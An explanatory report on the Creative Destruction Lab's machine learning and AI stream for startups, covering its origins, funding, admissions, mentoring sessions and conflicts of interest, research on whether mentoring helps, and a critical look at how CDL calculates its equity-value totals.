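# The Creative Destruction Lab's machine learning and AI stream for startups

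## What the AI stream is and how it began

The Creative Destruction Lab (CDL) is a nonprofit program that helps scientists and engineers turn inventions into companies. Ajay Agrawal, a professor at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, founded it there in 2012. In autumn 2015, CDL opened a separate track for companies working on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer program learns a task from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. CDL now calls this track its AI stream.

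CDL offers startups advice. For nine months, a group of new founders meets about every eight weeks with mentors, who are experienced founders, investors, scientists and economists. The mentors set each company a few tasks to finish before the next meeting. CDL charges no fees and takes no equity (a share in the ownership of the company), according to Startup Lithuania's *Creative Destruction Lab 2026/2027*, a notice of the latest call for applications. Donors, corporate sponsors and governments help pay for the program. Creative Destruction Lab (2026) called itself a nonprofit in a February press release, as did Hemmadi (2026) in *The Creative Destruction Lab is using data to reveal what makes startups successful*, an article for the Canadian business newsroom The Logic.

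CDL aims at seed-stage companies. Ethier (2018) reported in *Rotman's Creative Destruction Lab Blossoms Into $1.2B Engine* that most of the companies it admits have at least a working prototype or a proof of concept and are ready to raise a seed round, usually their first substantial money from outside investors. Some of that money comes from angel investors, who invest their own savings, and some from venture capitalists, who professionally invest a fund that other people and institutions have paid into. Unlike angels, who can decide alone, venture capitalists have to answer to their fund's backers. Because most startups fail, they usually look for companies that could grow large enough to make up for the failures. CDL's mentors include both kinds of investors.

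Agrawal started the program because Canada's universities produced strong research but few successful companies came out of it, a problem he had studied since his doctorate. In its own account of its history, Creative Destruction Lab (CDL) puts most of the blame on a failure in what it calls the "market for judgment". New founders have far more to do than they have time for and don't know what to do first. People who have built large companies do know, but founders have no easy way to get their advice. CDL therefore brought the two groups together in person at scheduled meetings. The diagnosis had nothing to do with AI, and CDL ran a general technology program for its first three years.

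### How streams and sites fit together

A stream is a track for one technology, with its own startups and mentors. A site is a university business school that hosts the program. In February 2026, Creative Destruction Lab counted 16 sites in ten countries. Its website menu has since added a seventeenth location, Cleveland, and lists 26 streams, from AI and quantum computing to oceans and minerals.

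Each site has its own academic leads and staff, who recruit the companies and run the sessions, while a central team called CDL-Global tries to keep the program consistent. The host universities also help shape the streams around local expertise. A founder therefore joins either the AI stream in Toronto or the one in Montreal, and the two have come to look for rather different companies.

### Why CDL bet on machine learning

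Agrawal gave his reasons in an interview for the Rotman School of Management's magazine (2018). He first discussed Chematria, a startup now called Atomwise, which came to CDL in its first year. Its founder, Abe Heifets, had a University of Toronto doctorate in computer science and biology and was using a new AI technique to search for drugs. Agrawal thought the technique could change how companies discover drugs, whereas most inventions would only have slightly improved the existing process.

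While CDL was working with Heifets, a team from the university's computer science department won ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify what is in a picture. The team used deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large numbers of examples. The team won by so much, Agrawal recalled, that all the finalists used deep learning the following year.

Agrawal concluded from these and other cases that AI was a general-purpose technology. Economists use the term for inventions such as the steam engine and electricity, which spread through most of the economy, keep improving, and set off further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Agrawal used it more loosely, to mean a technology that people could apply to many kinds of problem in many industries. His two stories give that claim some support, because Atomwise was also using deep learning. The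 same technique had worked on photographs and looked promising for molecules, which have little in common. But two cases are limited evidence, and Atomwise was a young company whose results were still to come. Agrawal offered the two cases only as examples of what had inspired the decision.

CDL's founder was also looking back from a time when the bet already seemed a good one. He was more cautious in public when the stream opened. In December 2015, while welcoming guests to a CDL conference, he said that nobody was certain whether an AI revolution was near or whether the field was only having "a brief reprieve from the AI winter", according to the University of Toronto's *Machine learning and the market for intelligence*. (An AI winter is a period when funding and interest fall because the field has disappointed people. There had been more than one.) "Bet" is probably the right word, because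 he thought the technology might matter enormously but did not claim to know that it would.

Creative Destruction Lab (CDL) says that it also based the stream on being close to leading researchers, and names Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. The field fits Agrawal's original complaint about Canada unusually well, because Canadian universities led the world in it but the companies might easily have grown up somewhere else. In December 2015, CDL gave one of its first annual awards to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which had funded this kind of research through the years when, according to the Rotman School of Management, experts considered it "peripheral, risky, and unexciting".

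### The objections

Agrawal told the Rotman School of Management that some of the people CDL consulted called the plan too narrow and said there weren't enough startups to fill an AI stream or enough investors interested in one. He didn't say who they were.

The worry about numbers seems to have been wrong. Joshua Gans, an economist at Rotman and CDL's chief economist, had pushed for the stream. He told Ethier that the team expected it to be "really hard" and then received "a ton of applications". Gans is not a neutral source, and the number of applications doesn't show how many of the companies were good, but CDL did fill the places.

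CDL largely accepted the point about investors and tried to change the situation. It recruited Shivon Zilis, a venture investor who had written a widely read survey of machine learning companies, and started the annual conference to interest Canadian business in the field.

Whether the plan was too narrow depends on whether Agrawal was right that machine learning is a general-purpose technology. A stream for farm equipment serves one industry, but if machine learning is useful nearly everywhere, a stream for it can take companies in medicine, banking and farming that share only a method. However, mentors who understand the method may know little about the industry a given company wants to sell to. By early 2018, Agrawal thought CDL had been about a year ahead of everyone else and regretted not starting sooner.

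### The launch and the first money

The stream almost certainly opened in the 2015/16 program year, as Creative Destruction Lab (CDL) says. In December 2015 the Rotman School of Management announced that CDL had launched a program exclusively for machine learning and AI ventures that autumn, and that the new group doubled CDL's yearly intake. In the early 2018 interview Agrawal said that CDL had added the AI group "last year", which would mean 2016/17, but elsewhere in the same interview he dated the conference meant to support the stream to 2015. CDL says the stream launched as a program in "machine intelligence" and was the first of its kind in the world. The claim to be first is harder to settle because it is CDL's own, though it agrees with Agrawal's estimate of a year's lead.

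The stream's first substantial funding on record came in 2016, at least some months after its first companies had joined the program. Joseph Rotman, the donor after whom the business school is named, had become a champion of CDL soon after it began. In 2015, a $30 million gift from his estate and $15 million more from the school and the university created the Rotman Catalyst Fund, which backs new projects at the school. According to Creative Destruction Lab, the fund's first investments in CDL totaled $4.1 million in 2016, for streams in machine learning and quantum computing. CDL doesn't say how much went to each, so $4.1 million is the most the machine learning stream could have received from that grant.

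In October 2016, RBC, Canada's largest bank, became a founding partner of CDL's "machine learning initiative" and donated money toward its programming. University of Toronto's *Artificial intelligence research and startups at U of T get boost from RBC* (2016) reported the donation but not the amount. RBC opened its own machine learning research group in Toronto at the same time, so it had reasons to want more people in the field nearby. Because the bank was funding the program rather than investing in the startups, its donation is little evidence of whether the sceptics had been right about investors. In 2018 the federal government granted $25 million over five years to CDL as a whole.

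### From "machine learning" to "AI"

CDL seems never to have switched completely from one name to the other. The December 2015 announcement already used both terms. RBC (2016) called the program a "Machine Learning Initiative" and in the same sentence said it focused on companies using artificial intelligence. By early 2018 Agrawal was talking about "our AI stream", while its leading mentors were still called the Machine Learning Seven.

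Creative Destruction Lab lists a further $2.8 million from the Catalyst Fund in 2018 for "creating AI, space and blockchain streams", although an AI stream had by then existed for more than two years. The money may have gone toward enlarging the old stream under its new name. The listing is not evidence of a second AI stream in Toronto.

Meanwhile the program spread beyond Toronto, first to the University of British Columbia in 2016/17 and then to Calgary, Montreal and Halifax a year later. Paris and Wisconsin joined in 2020, followed by Seattle, Estonia, Berlin and Melbourne over the next few years. CDL also planned to open at New York University in the autumn of 2018, but that expansion apparently didn't last, since New York is missing from the list of sites CDL published in February 2026. The important addition for AI was Montreal, where the business school HEC Montréal hosts the site.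 Bengio is based in the city, and its machine learning research community rivals Toronto's.

### What the two sites look for in 2026

Toronto's stream has become more specialized. For the 2026/27 program year, Creative Destruction Lab asked for founders who use AI "as the foundation for scientific discovery". It wanted systems that generate hypotheses, simulate experiments, improve designs, or act and learn in complex environments such as automated laboratories. Companies had to be at the pre-seed or seed stage.

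The examples that CDL attached to the call are broader than that headline. They include robot control and software agents that learn from the real world and then work on their own in "labs, factories, and field environments", and automating a factory is not scientific discovery in the ordinary sense. CDL also told applicants that its list was not exhaustive. The University of Toronto's *Creative Destruction Lab* describes the AI stream more broadly still, as taking companies with core innovations in machine learning, including language, computer vision and generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). Where the two differ, the call is the better guide for founders, since CDL's staff choose the companies. But someone with a good language-model startup and no link to science would lose nothing by asking the Toronto office whether it qualifies.

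We can only guess why Toronto narrowed its remit. It may have needed a more selective criterion, since only a small and unusual set of companies used machine learning in 2015, but requiring it in 2026 would exclude very few software startups. The new remit is also close to Toronto's original focus, since Atomwise used AI for scientific discovery.

Montreal has the more general remit. In its call for the 2025/26 year, Creative Destruction Lab invited companies that apply AI to products, services and business processes, companies "advancing the frontier of AI itself", and companies "fixing the problems that AI can create". It listed large language models, computer vision and data infrastructure among the technologies, and health, finance, cybersecurity, sport and climate among the uses. It would also consider projects that were not yet companies. Founders there also get access to researchers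 at two Montreal organizations, the AI institute Mila and the research consortium IVADO.

The clause about AI's problems gives AI safety startups a real but narrow opening. CDL didn't explain which problems it had in mind, and the closest of its examples is cybersecurity. In the same call, CDL describes suitable applicants as founders who use applied AI to solve a problem in a particular industry. A company that tests models for dangerous behaviour, for example, would seem to qualify under the clause about AI's problems, but would have to argue that it fits the description of applicants.

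According to Startup Lithuania's notice, applications for 2026/27 closed on 24 July 2026. Toronto's sessions run from October to June. A founder reading about the stream in December 2026 would therefore be preparing for the following year, and either site could again change what it covers for that year.

### The partnership with OpenAI

CDL has also made an arrangement with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. CDL describes two tiers of support. CDL startups receive credits for using OpenAI's models, and higher rate limits, which let them send the models more requests in a given time. A smaller group of "high-performing companies" works directly with OpenAI's staff, who give them technical help and early looks at research. Those companies can also give feedback that OpenAI uses in developing its products.

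The offer covers startups across CDL's network, so it is not a reason to choose the AI stream over another. Its value is hard to judge because the summary omits the date, the amount of the credits and how CDL or OpenAI picks the smaller group. Credits are worth most to a company that would have built on OpenAI's models anyway. They also give a company that is still choosing a supplier a reason to pick OpenAI, and its founder might want to know how much the models will cost once the credits run out.

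The startup partnership is easy to confuse with a separate program reported earlier. *OpenAI and Creative Destruction Lab team to help charities adopt AI* (Hemmadi, 2025), published on 8 October 2025, described a 12-month program in which CDL's staff and OpenAI's engineers would help five nonprofits, including the Canadian Cancer Society, plan and build AI tools. That program grew out of CDL's work on getting large businesses to use AI, and its date doesn't show when the startup partnership began.

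## Going through the program: admission, sessions, mentors and whether the advice helps

The AI stream is free and doesn't promise investment, but a startup may raise money from its mentors. Creative Destruction Lab's *A.I. Stream 2018-19*, a listing for applicants to the Montreal site, described mentors who "typically offer significant capital investment". The Haskayne School of Business, which hosts the Calgary site, was more careful in its *CDL*, telling founders that the more time they gave to their objectives, the better their chances of staying in the program and getting money from mentors.

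In return, founders have to attend the sessions, keep CDL's staff informed and work with business students. CDL also keeps word-for-word transcripts of what mentors and founders say to each other, and lets academics study them once it has removed identifying details. Founders can opt out or ask CDL to delete their data. Only eight startups had asked for deletion by the end of 2024, according to *Database, Methodological Tools, and Research Opportunities* (Sariri, Gatov and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mostly by CDL's own staff.

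The same paper gives another reason the market for judgment fails. Investors mostly give advice as an extra to companies they fund, so a founder who needs advice to become worth funding has nowhere to get it. CDL also thinks that some regions turn good ideas into companies more often than others largely because they have more people with this kind of judgment. CDL can't test this hypothesis well with data on its own startups, because it concerns whole economies. Nobody pays for the advice at CDL's sessions, so mentors ration it by choosing which companies get their time.

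### Getting in

Applicants describe their technology, their first customer, their competitors and how they will protect their invention. CDL then interviews the more promising ones about their business and science. About 15,000 startups had applied by 2024 and 3,565 had taken part, or about one in four, though the rate for the AI stream may differ. According to Cormier's 2022 master's thesis at HEC Montréal, *Enough fuel in the tank*, CDL's Montreal staff interviewed about 100 companies a year and accepted 50. Half joined a group for general uses of AI, and the other half joined one for logistics and supply chains.

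Startups can get into CDL without a prototype. Sariri (2025), in *The Economics of Advice*, found that only 23% of the startups in the 2018/19 intake had one when they applied. According to Hemmadi, a study of over 5,000 CDL applications found that founders who used passionate language but lacked experience, contacts, capital or intellectual property were more likely to be rejected.

Founders also rank the sites and streams they would like to join, while each stream's leaders at each site rank the startups. In 2018/19, CDL combined the rankings with the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which matches two groups so that no startup and stream would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The ranking matters for AI companies because CDL offers them four locations, according to its *Apply to the CDL program*. In Paris, CDL mainly wants "Physical AI" such as robots for 2026/27. The Paris version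 of *Apply to the CDL program* also lists companies that verify and monitor AI systems, which gives AI safety startups a clearer opening there than in Montreal.

### What happens at a session

About a week before each session, mentors receive a short dossier on every startup in their stream at that site. It covers the founders' proposed objectives for the next eight weeks, their progress on the previous ones, and the startup's finances. In 2018/19, a typical group had about 18 startups and 19 investor-mentors.

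In the morning, founders meet privately with four to six mentors to go through the proposed objectives. The format varies. Cormier describes four 20-minute meetings in Montreal, each with three or four mentors. Under the *2023 24 CDL Mentor Charter*, one mentor proposes three objectives for the company and another can accept, change or replace them.

In the afternoon, everyone gathers in a classroom. The mentor who set the objectives introduces the company in about a minute, and a professor moderates a debate until the group settles on three objectives. Each must be something an outsider can check and the company can finish in eight weeks. CDL tells mentors that "acquire a pilot customer" is better than "creating a pitch deck", since a founder can finish a pitch deck without it being any good.

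The founders then leave the room. The moderator takes the startups one at a time and asks which mentors will pledge four hours of help before the next session. At most three mentors can take on each startup. If no mentor volunteers, the startup is out of the program. Scientists and economists may also volunteer, but their offers don't keep a startup in. In 2018/19 the most common number of pledges was one.

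BCBusiness' *UBC-based Creative Destruction Lab promises to change the world several times over* reported that founders in Vancouver learned by email the next day whether their startups would continue. CDL's staff help the remaining startups arrange the mentoring, and also check which objectives each company has finished. The cycle runs four times, and then companies and mentors from all the sites meet for a final session.

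CDL tells mentors to pledge time where they can help, and not to treat the vote as a grade. But in its charter, CDL also asks them to consider whether a company is likely to grow large. One Vancouver mentor turned down an applicant because the idea was too small, but told BCBusiness it was "a great local business". Paul Cubbon, who ran the Vancouver program, similarly said in UBC's *rewarding returns* that when his group went from 25 startups to 13, it didn't mean the startups that had left would fail.

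Sariri found that only 7% of the startups dropped at the second session ever raised capital, compared with 45% of the whole intake. Mentors may have been good at spotting weak companies, but the dropped companies also lost regular access to many investors, which could have made it harder for them to raise money.

### An invented startup's first two sessions

In this invented example, two engineers have a company called Millrace. They have trained a model that uses vibration recordings to predict when pumps at water plants will break.

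In October the founders propose to hire a salesperson, build a customer dashboard and raise $1 million. At a meeting that morning, a mentor who once sold an industrial software company asks where the recordings come from. They all come from one city, whose permission to use them runs out in the spring. By late afternoon the group has replaced all three objectives. Millrace must now test its model at two plants it has no data from, ask 15 plant managers what a breakdown costs them, and get a written agreement for the city's data.

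The software founder pledges four hours to Millrace. A machine learning professor also volunteers, but the professor's offer doesn't count toward keeping the company in the program. If the software founder had missed the session for a board meeting, Millrace might have been dropped in October, even though its model and prospects would have been the same.

By December the founders have the data agreement, but the model has given so many false alarms at one new plant that the operators ignore it. This needn't rule them out, because finding the cause could be their next objective. The bigger problem is that most of the managers they interviewed replace their pumps on a fixed schedule and would pay little to change. The mentor suggests chemical plants, where a stopped pump costs far more, but the founders spend most of their time defending the water business, and she decides she can't help them.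 Another investor likes the idea but doesn't raise his hand because he owns part of a competitor. Nobody else pledges, and Millrace leaves without having tried chemical plants, which might have suited it.

### Who the mentors were

CDL's early AI mentors included people who had already built and sold AI companies. Agrawal described two of the "Machine Learning Seven", or ML7, in University of Toronto's *'We will have raised Canada's game'*. William Tunstall-Pedoe, who flew in from Cambridge, England, every eight weeks, had founded Evi. Amazon bought Evi in 2012 and used the technology in its voice assistant, Alexa. Barney Pell, who came from San Francisco, had led an 85-person NASA team that, according to Agrawal, flew the first AI into deep space. He had then built Powerset, which Microsoft bought.

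Shivon Zilis, the investor CDL had recruited for the stream, was a partner at the venture firm Bloomberg Beta, where she led investments in machine intelligence. Elon Musk later recruited her, and she worked at his companies Tesla and Neuralink, which makes brain implants. She also sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Those jobs suggest that CDL noticed her early, but they don't show how much she helped its startups.

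The Montreal site advertised Patrick Pichette, Google's former chief financial officer, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio for its 2018/19 stream. Under the 2023/24 rules, only a business mentor like Pichette could have kept a company in the program. Those rules also required business mentors to attend at least three of the four main sessions, but scientists only two. A founder applying because of a famous name may want to ask how often that person attends.

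### When an adviser may also invest

Mentors who invest benefit from giving their time because they meet companies they might want to fund. They can also watch how founders respond to criticism over several months, which is hard to learn from a pitch. Mohaddeseh Heydari Nejad, an economist at the University of Toronto, studied 1,800 startups and 1,500 mentors at CDL and concluded that mentoring improved companies and helped mentors identify the good ones. Baggott (2024), in *Measuring the impact of mentoring for entrepreneurs*, reported that mentors also learned a good deal from one another's impressions. One respected mentor's enthusiasm or doubts about a startup may therefore influence the other mentors.

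Mentors who invest have a conflict of interest because they gain from buying shares cheaply, while the founder wants a high price. Venture capitalists, who need a few very large successes, may also favor risks that don't suit a founder with only one company. And a mentor may own part of a competitor, as with Millrace.

CDL mostly leaves people to manage conflicts of interest themselves. Under its charter, CDL does not mediate conflicts arising from mentors' jobs, investments or advisory posts, but encourages mentors to step away from such conflicts. Mentors must keep what they hear confidential. CDL also bans "predatory investing behaviour" and can ask offenders to leave, but the charter doesn't define the term. Corporate sponsors may also attend sessions. CDL encourages founders to share in sessions only what they would be comfortable making public, and to save the rest for their own mentors.

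Sariri gives reasons to think the conflict does limited damage. Other investors would notice a mentor who behaved selfishly, information spreads quickly, and a mentor can't shut out rivals because a startup may have several mentors. These reasons are plausible, but Sariri statistically tested only whether financial motives explain why angel investors and venture capitalists help with different tasks. The tests don't show whether mentors ever give advice that serves their own interests.

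### Which AI startups the Montreal mentors kept

Cormier's thesis is especially useful to AI founders because it covers only AI companies. Of the 98 that started the Montreal program in 2018/19 and 2019/20, 64 reached the second session, 51 the third and 38 the fourth. The first vote removed the largest share, about a third.

Cormier and a second reader scored each company's technological resources from its application documents, then tested whether those resources predicted which companies the mentors kept. Most of them, including patents, made no clear difference. The results supported only one hypothesis, that privileged access to data would help, whether a startup collected the data itself or got it through a partner. Companies with such access had about four times the odds of surviving the first vote, but this result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p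 = 0.046), and with so many comparisons at several stages it could easily be luck. The effect also disappeared after the first session.

Location seemed to matter more. Other things being equal, a typical company from Quebec had about an 82% chance of surviving the first vote, compared with 57% for a company from elsewhere. Local mentors may have preferred nearby companies or already known more about them. Quebec's applicants may also have been better.

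Startups whose products were already in commercial use did worse at the first vote than startups still running pilots. Cormier suspected that the more advanced companies already had advisers and so needed CDL's less. If so, a founder with paying customers should arrive with a specific problem that a mentor could help solve. But the thesis has no data on how these companies did after CDL, so it can't show whether the mentors chose well.

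### What an extra hour of advice is worth

Sariri's study is the best evidence on whether the advice works. It covers 253 startups and 192 mentors (148 venture capitalists and 44 angels) from 2018/19. The startups came from seven specialized streams, including AI, and one general stream. Sariri followed them until mid-2023 and checked whether each had raised more money than the median startup in its stream, whether its valuation was above the median, and whether it was still in business.

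Better startups probably attract more mentors, so they might do well even if the advice were useless. To get around this, Sariri used the morning meetings, for which CDL's staff choose mentors whose expertise suits each company. Some of those mentors miss the next session because of other commitments, which should have little to do with a startup's quality. A company whose well-matched mentors are away therefore gets less help by chance.

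Each additional matched mentor who attended led to about 0.85 more hours of pledged mentoring. Sariri then estimated how success varied with the part of mentoring that attendance explained. The table shows those estimates alongside an ordinary comparison, which adjusts for things like the founders' experience and earlier funding but doesn't use the schedule conflicts.

| Outcome by mid-2023 | Share of all startups | Gain per extra hour, ordinary comparison | Gain per extra hour, using schedule conflicts |
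|---|---|---|---|
| Above-median funding | 43.1% | 1.3 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
| Above-median valuation | 43.1% | 1.3 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
| Still in business | 86.6% | 0.5 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

Sariri summarizes the funding result as an increase of about 3% (1.3 percentage points on a base of 43.1%). The schedule-based estimate is closer to 4%, with an uncertainty range of about 1.0 to 2.2 points. If every hour helped equally, a four-hour pledge would raise a typical startup's chance of above-median funding from 43% to a little under 50%.

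Sariri's finding calls for some caution because it relies on the hours that mentors pledged from the second session onward, not the hours they delivered, although CDL does check that mentors keep their promises. Dropped startups also stopped meeting new mentors, so a company's quality could have affected the results. Sariri reran the analysis one session at a time to address this and still found a benefit. A harder problem is that mentors who turn up may also invest or introduce the founders to someone who will, and money raised is one of the outcomes. The schedule conflicts provide fairly convincing evidence that contact with suitable mentors helped, but it is less certain that the advice alone was responsible.

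### "Do less and learn more"

Sariri also compared the objectives founders brought to a session with the ones they left with, 4,542 in all. Some objectives were to learn, either through analysis, such as studying a market, or through experiments, such as testing a machine learning model on new data. The rest were to carry out plans or to acquire money, staff or patents.

Mentors consistently moved founders toward learning. Market and product research took up a 50% larger share of the final objectives than of the proposed ones, and business planning a 30% larger share. The share for sales and marketing fell by 25%, and the share for developing and launching technology fell by 30%. Sariri describes this as advice to "do less and learn more". Mentors seem to have wanted founders to learn first, because startups that had finished more learning tasks shifted toward hiring, selling and raising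 money at later sessions.

Finding out whether anyone wants a product before hiring people to sell it is sensible advice, but Sariri's estimates of success are for hours of mentoring and don't prove that this particular advice caused the gains. Founders might also consider which mentors can help with which tasks. When most of a startup's objectives were experiments, angels were 14 percentage points more likely than venture capitalists to pledge their time, relative to their usual willingness. The difference came mainly from angels who had built and sold companies. Venture capitalists were more inclined to help with planning and with building an organization.

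CDL has since found that early business advice can be less useful in fields where nobody has much commercial experience. Hemmadi reported in August 2026 that CDL now asks mentors in its most technical streams to hold back such advice until later sessions. Avi Goldfarb, CDL's chief data scientist, gave quantum computing as the example and said that in such fields "no one really knows anything". Hemmadi didn't say whether the change covers AI. Delaying business advice would make more sense for a Toronto startup building automated laboratories than for one selling software to banks.

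### Whether to join at all

The study grew out of Sariri's seven-year research fellowship at CDL, where Sariri also led the research and development group. A disclosure for a later paper by Sariri, Neal and colleagues lists paid work for CDL, and *The role of mentorship within university accelerators* (Sariri, 2022) presented related research done jointly with Agrawal. These ties do not make the results wrong, and *Management Science*, a leading academic journal, published the study after outside review. The study's data files are available for others to check.

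The larger limitation for someone deciding whether to apply is that Sariri only compared admitted startups, those that got more mentoring with those that got less. The results give founders in the program a good reason to seek more time with suitable mentors, but they don't show that joining is better than spending those nine months on the company. They also don't include a separate estimate for AI startups.

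Baek and Hegde (2026), in *Beyond Demo Day*, estimated that most accelerators (startup programs like CDL) left companies worse off than if they had joined none, while a few produced large gains. CDL could be one of the few. Researchers could test this by comparing the startups CDL barely accepted with those it barely rejected, and CDL has kept records on about 15,000 applicants.

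## Checking the claims about size and success

According to the University of Toronto, Agrawal said in early 2018 that, to CDL's knowledge, it had "the greatest concentration of AI-based companies of any program on Earth". The university's earlier article, *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016), made the weaker claim that CDL's 50 AI companies were one of the greatest concentrations in any program.

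The counts behind the claim don't quite match. According to Creative Destruction Lab (CDL), the new stream doubled Toronto's intake to 50 companies in 2015/16, so about 25 would have been AI companies. The university counted 50 AI companies in October 2016. Agrawal said CDL accepted 100 for 2017/18, but he gave 50 as the previous year's total for the general and AI groups together. He probably skipped a year, since CDL dates that total to 2015/16. If so, the AI intake went from about 25 to 50 to 100, which fits his remark that CDL had "doubled our intake again". He didn't say whether the 100 included companies at the newer sites.

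Even with firm counts, the claim would be hard to test. An AI company could be one that invents new machine learning methods or one that uses existing methods in a product. "Program" could mean one stream in Toronto or the whole of CDL. "Concentration" could mean the number of AI companies in a program or their share of all its companies. If it means the share, even a small accelerator scores 100% if it takes only AI companies.

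A test would also need a count for a rival, and Agrawal gave none. The obvious rival is Y Combinator, a California accelerator that takes companies from every field. If an accelerator like that admitted 200 companies in a year, half would have had to be AI companies to equal CDL's 100. That share would have been hard to reach in 2017, so Agrawal may well have been right. It would be much easier to reach in 2026, when most new software startups use AI in some way, so repeating the claim in the present tense would require a new count. Agrawal said in 2018 that other countries had started AI programs and that CDL was "running fast just to keep our position".

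CDL's dataset gives a better idea of the stream's size over time. Sariri and colleagues put 17% of the 3,565 startups that had joined CDL by 2023/24 in the AI stream, which is the oldest specialized stream and, by this count, the largest. That is about 606 companies, or an average of 67 a year across all sites. If the stream took 175 in its first three years, it averaged about 72 a year over the next six, so it seems to have stopped growing after its early doublings. The count excludes AI companies in other streams, such as the Montreal companies that applied AI to supply chains.

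### How CDL arrives at $51 billion

CDL measures its success by "equity value creation". CDL's *2024-25 CDL-Atlantic Year in Review* (2025) put the total at CA$51 billion and set a goal of $100 billion by 2027. CDL's original goal was $50 million within five years. By October 2018 the total had passed CA$3 billion, according to a notice from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2018), the federal department that was giving CDL a grant.

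Equity value here means what a whole company would be worth at the price investors last paid for part of it. Nobody has paid the full amount, and the founders might not be able to sell their own shares at that price.

CDL's staff look up funding rounds in commercial databases and ask founders and investors for the terms. They record the pre-money valuation, which is what a company was worth before the new money came in. For example, if a startup raises $2 million and CDL knows that the investors got 10% of the company, then the company was worth $20 million after the deal and CDL records $18 million.

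Founders and investors sometimes won't reveal what share of the company the investors bought. According to Sariri and colleagues, CDL then records the company's value before the deal as four times the money raised, or $8 million for a $2 million investment. This assumes that the investors bought 20% of the company, since $2 million is a fifth of the resulting $10 million. If they bought 10%, the company was worth $18 million before the deal, and CDL's figure is $10 million too low. If they bought 40%, it was worth $3 million, and CDL's figure is $5 million too high.

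The rule could therefore make the total too high or too low. Sariri and colleagues mark the estimated valuations in the dataset but don't report how many there are. Creative Destruction Lab's *CDL-Atlantic Year in Review 2023-24* credited alumni of the Halifax site with raising $408 million and having $1.6 billion in equity value, 3.9 times the amount raised. In the whole dataset, the average valuation is 3.8 times the average amount raised. CDL would get ratios like these if it had estimated most of the valuations, but also if startups really do tend to sell about a fifth of their shares.

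The total does roughly match the dataset. Sariri and colleagues found that 789 startups, or 22% of those that took part, raised money after joining, and that their average valuation was US$36.2 million. Multiplying the number of startups by the average valuation gives about US$28.6 billion, close to the US$30 billion the paper reports for September 2024. That was roughly CA$40 billion, so CA$51 billion a year later is believable. The same calculation for money raised gives US$7.6 billion, a weaker match for the US$9.3 billion the paper reports.

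### What the total leaves out

CDL's first goal covered graduates of the program, while its current total covers every company that took part, which would include those that mentors dropped after a single session. CDL lists more than 2,900 participating companies but only about 900 alumni. Monash University, which hosts the Melbourne site, mistakenly describes the 2,900 as having completed the program.

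CDL's method also seems to count a company's whole value, including what it was worth before it joined the program. Nearly half of the startups said they had already raised more than $500,000 from outside investors. Sariri and colleagues describe no step for removing a company's last valuation from the total if the company later fails. CDL may do this, but a funder who relies on the total should ask whether it does.

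Other programs can claim many of the same companies, since 69% of startups in the dataset had taken part in another startup program. If each program reported equity value as CDL does, a single successful company could appear in several totals. The $51 billion figure measures how valuable CDL's companies have become, but Sariri's estimate of the effect of an extra hour of mentoring is much better evidence of how much CDL helped them.

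### How reliable the dataset is

These figures come from a December 2024 draft that the authors marked "Preliminary & Incomplete". The version that Sariri and colleagues published in August 2025 still has about 15,000 applicants and nearly 2,000 mentors. But the number of founders rose from about 6,500 to 9,000, and the number of technology fields fell from 28 to 27.

The new number of founders is probably a correction. The draft also gave an average of 2.35 founders per startup, which would mean about 8,400 founders across 3,565 startups, far more than 6,500. The published abstract has no figures for valuations, money raised or the AI stream's share, so anyone quoting the draft's figures should check them against the full published paper.

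Most of the authors have worked for CDL, and they include Goldfarb and CDL's chief executive, Sonia Sennik. Sariri and colleagues disclose that the federal government's Strategic Innovation Fund was the research's main funder. CDL also judges its own success by its sites' funding records, but makes each site's leaders responsible for their accuracy. People may search harder for a missing success than for a missing failure, though this arrangement is no reason to think anyone invented numbers.

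### Most of the value is in a few companies

An average valuation of US$36.2 million is a poor guide to what a typical startup can expect. It leaves out the 78% of startups with no recorded funding after CDL, and a few very large companies pull it up. Among the startups that raised money, about 64% had got no further than a seed round. Only 6% had reached a Series B, usually the third substantial round.

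Results were uneven among the 253 startups of 2018/19. In *Are Angel Investors More Likely than Venture Capitalists to Drive Entrepreneurial Experimentation?* (2023), Sariri reported their valuations about three years after the program. Sariri later updated them to mid-2023. The totals and shares below are calculated from those figures.

| Valuations of the 2018/19 startups | About three years later | Mid-2023 |
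|---|---|---|
| Average | $3.8 million | $10.1 million |
| Median | $0 | $0 |
| Highest | $132 million | $507 million |
| Total | $956 million | $2.5 billion |
| Share held by the top company | 14% | 20% |

The later figures are in Canadian dollars, and the earlier ones appear to be too. The average more than doubled between the two dates, while the median stayed at zero. By mid-2023, one company accounted for a fifth of the total. Without it, the average would have been about $8.1 million.

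A valuation of zero means that CDL had no later funding round from which to work out a value, not that the startup failed. A company that funded itself from sales and never needed investors would also be valued at zero, and 87% of the group was still in business. Equity value is a poor measure for a founder who wants to build that kind of company.

Sariri compared the $10 million average with an earlier sample of startups, whose valuations had risen by $2.24 million over the eight years after they first raised venture capital. The comparison favors CDL, but those startups got their first funding between 2002 and 2010, when investors paid different prices. It also relies on averages, which a single company can change considerably.

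About 45% of the 2018/19 startups raised money after the program, compared with only 22% of all CDL startups. Recent groups have had less time to raise money, which must explain part of the gap. Incomplete records may also contribute, since Sariri checked one group by hand, while CDL's staff have to follow thousands of companies.

The largest single success on record is Xanadu, a quantum computing company rather than an AI company. In March 2026 it became the first CDL company to go public, according to Creative Destruction Lab. The law firm Bennett Jones, in *Crane Harbor Completes Business Combination with Xanadu Quantum Technologies* (2026), put its estimated value at about US$3.1 billion. That is a tenth of the total value CDL counted for all its companies in 2024. CDL doesn't publish a total for the AI stream, so the $51 billion doesn't show how well that stream has done.

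### What happened to six AI companies

Atomwise is one of CDL's best-known AI companies, but it attended three years before the AI stream opened, so it can't count as one of the stream's successes.

In October 2018, CDL named Deep Genomics, which uses AI to discover drugs, as one of its alumni, but didn't give the company's year or stream. Deep Genomics raised US$180 million in 2021. The company now lists Brian O'Callaghan as chief executive and its founder, Brendan Frey, as chief innovation officer. Frey was already a professor at the University of Toronto with a strong reputation in the field, so he might have found investors without CDL.

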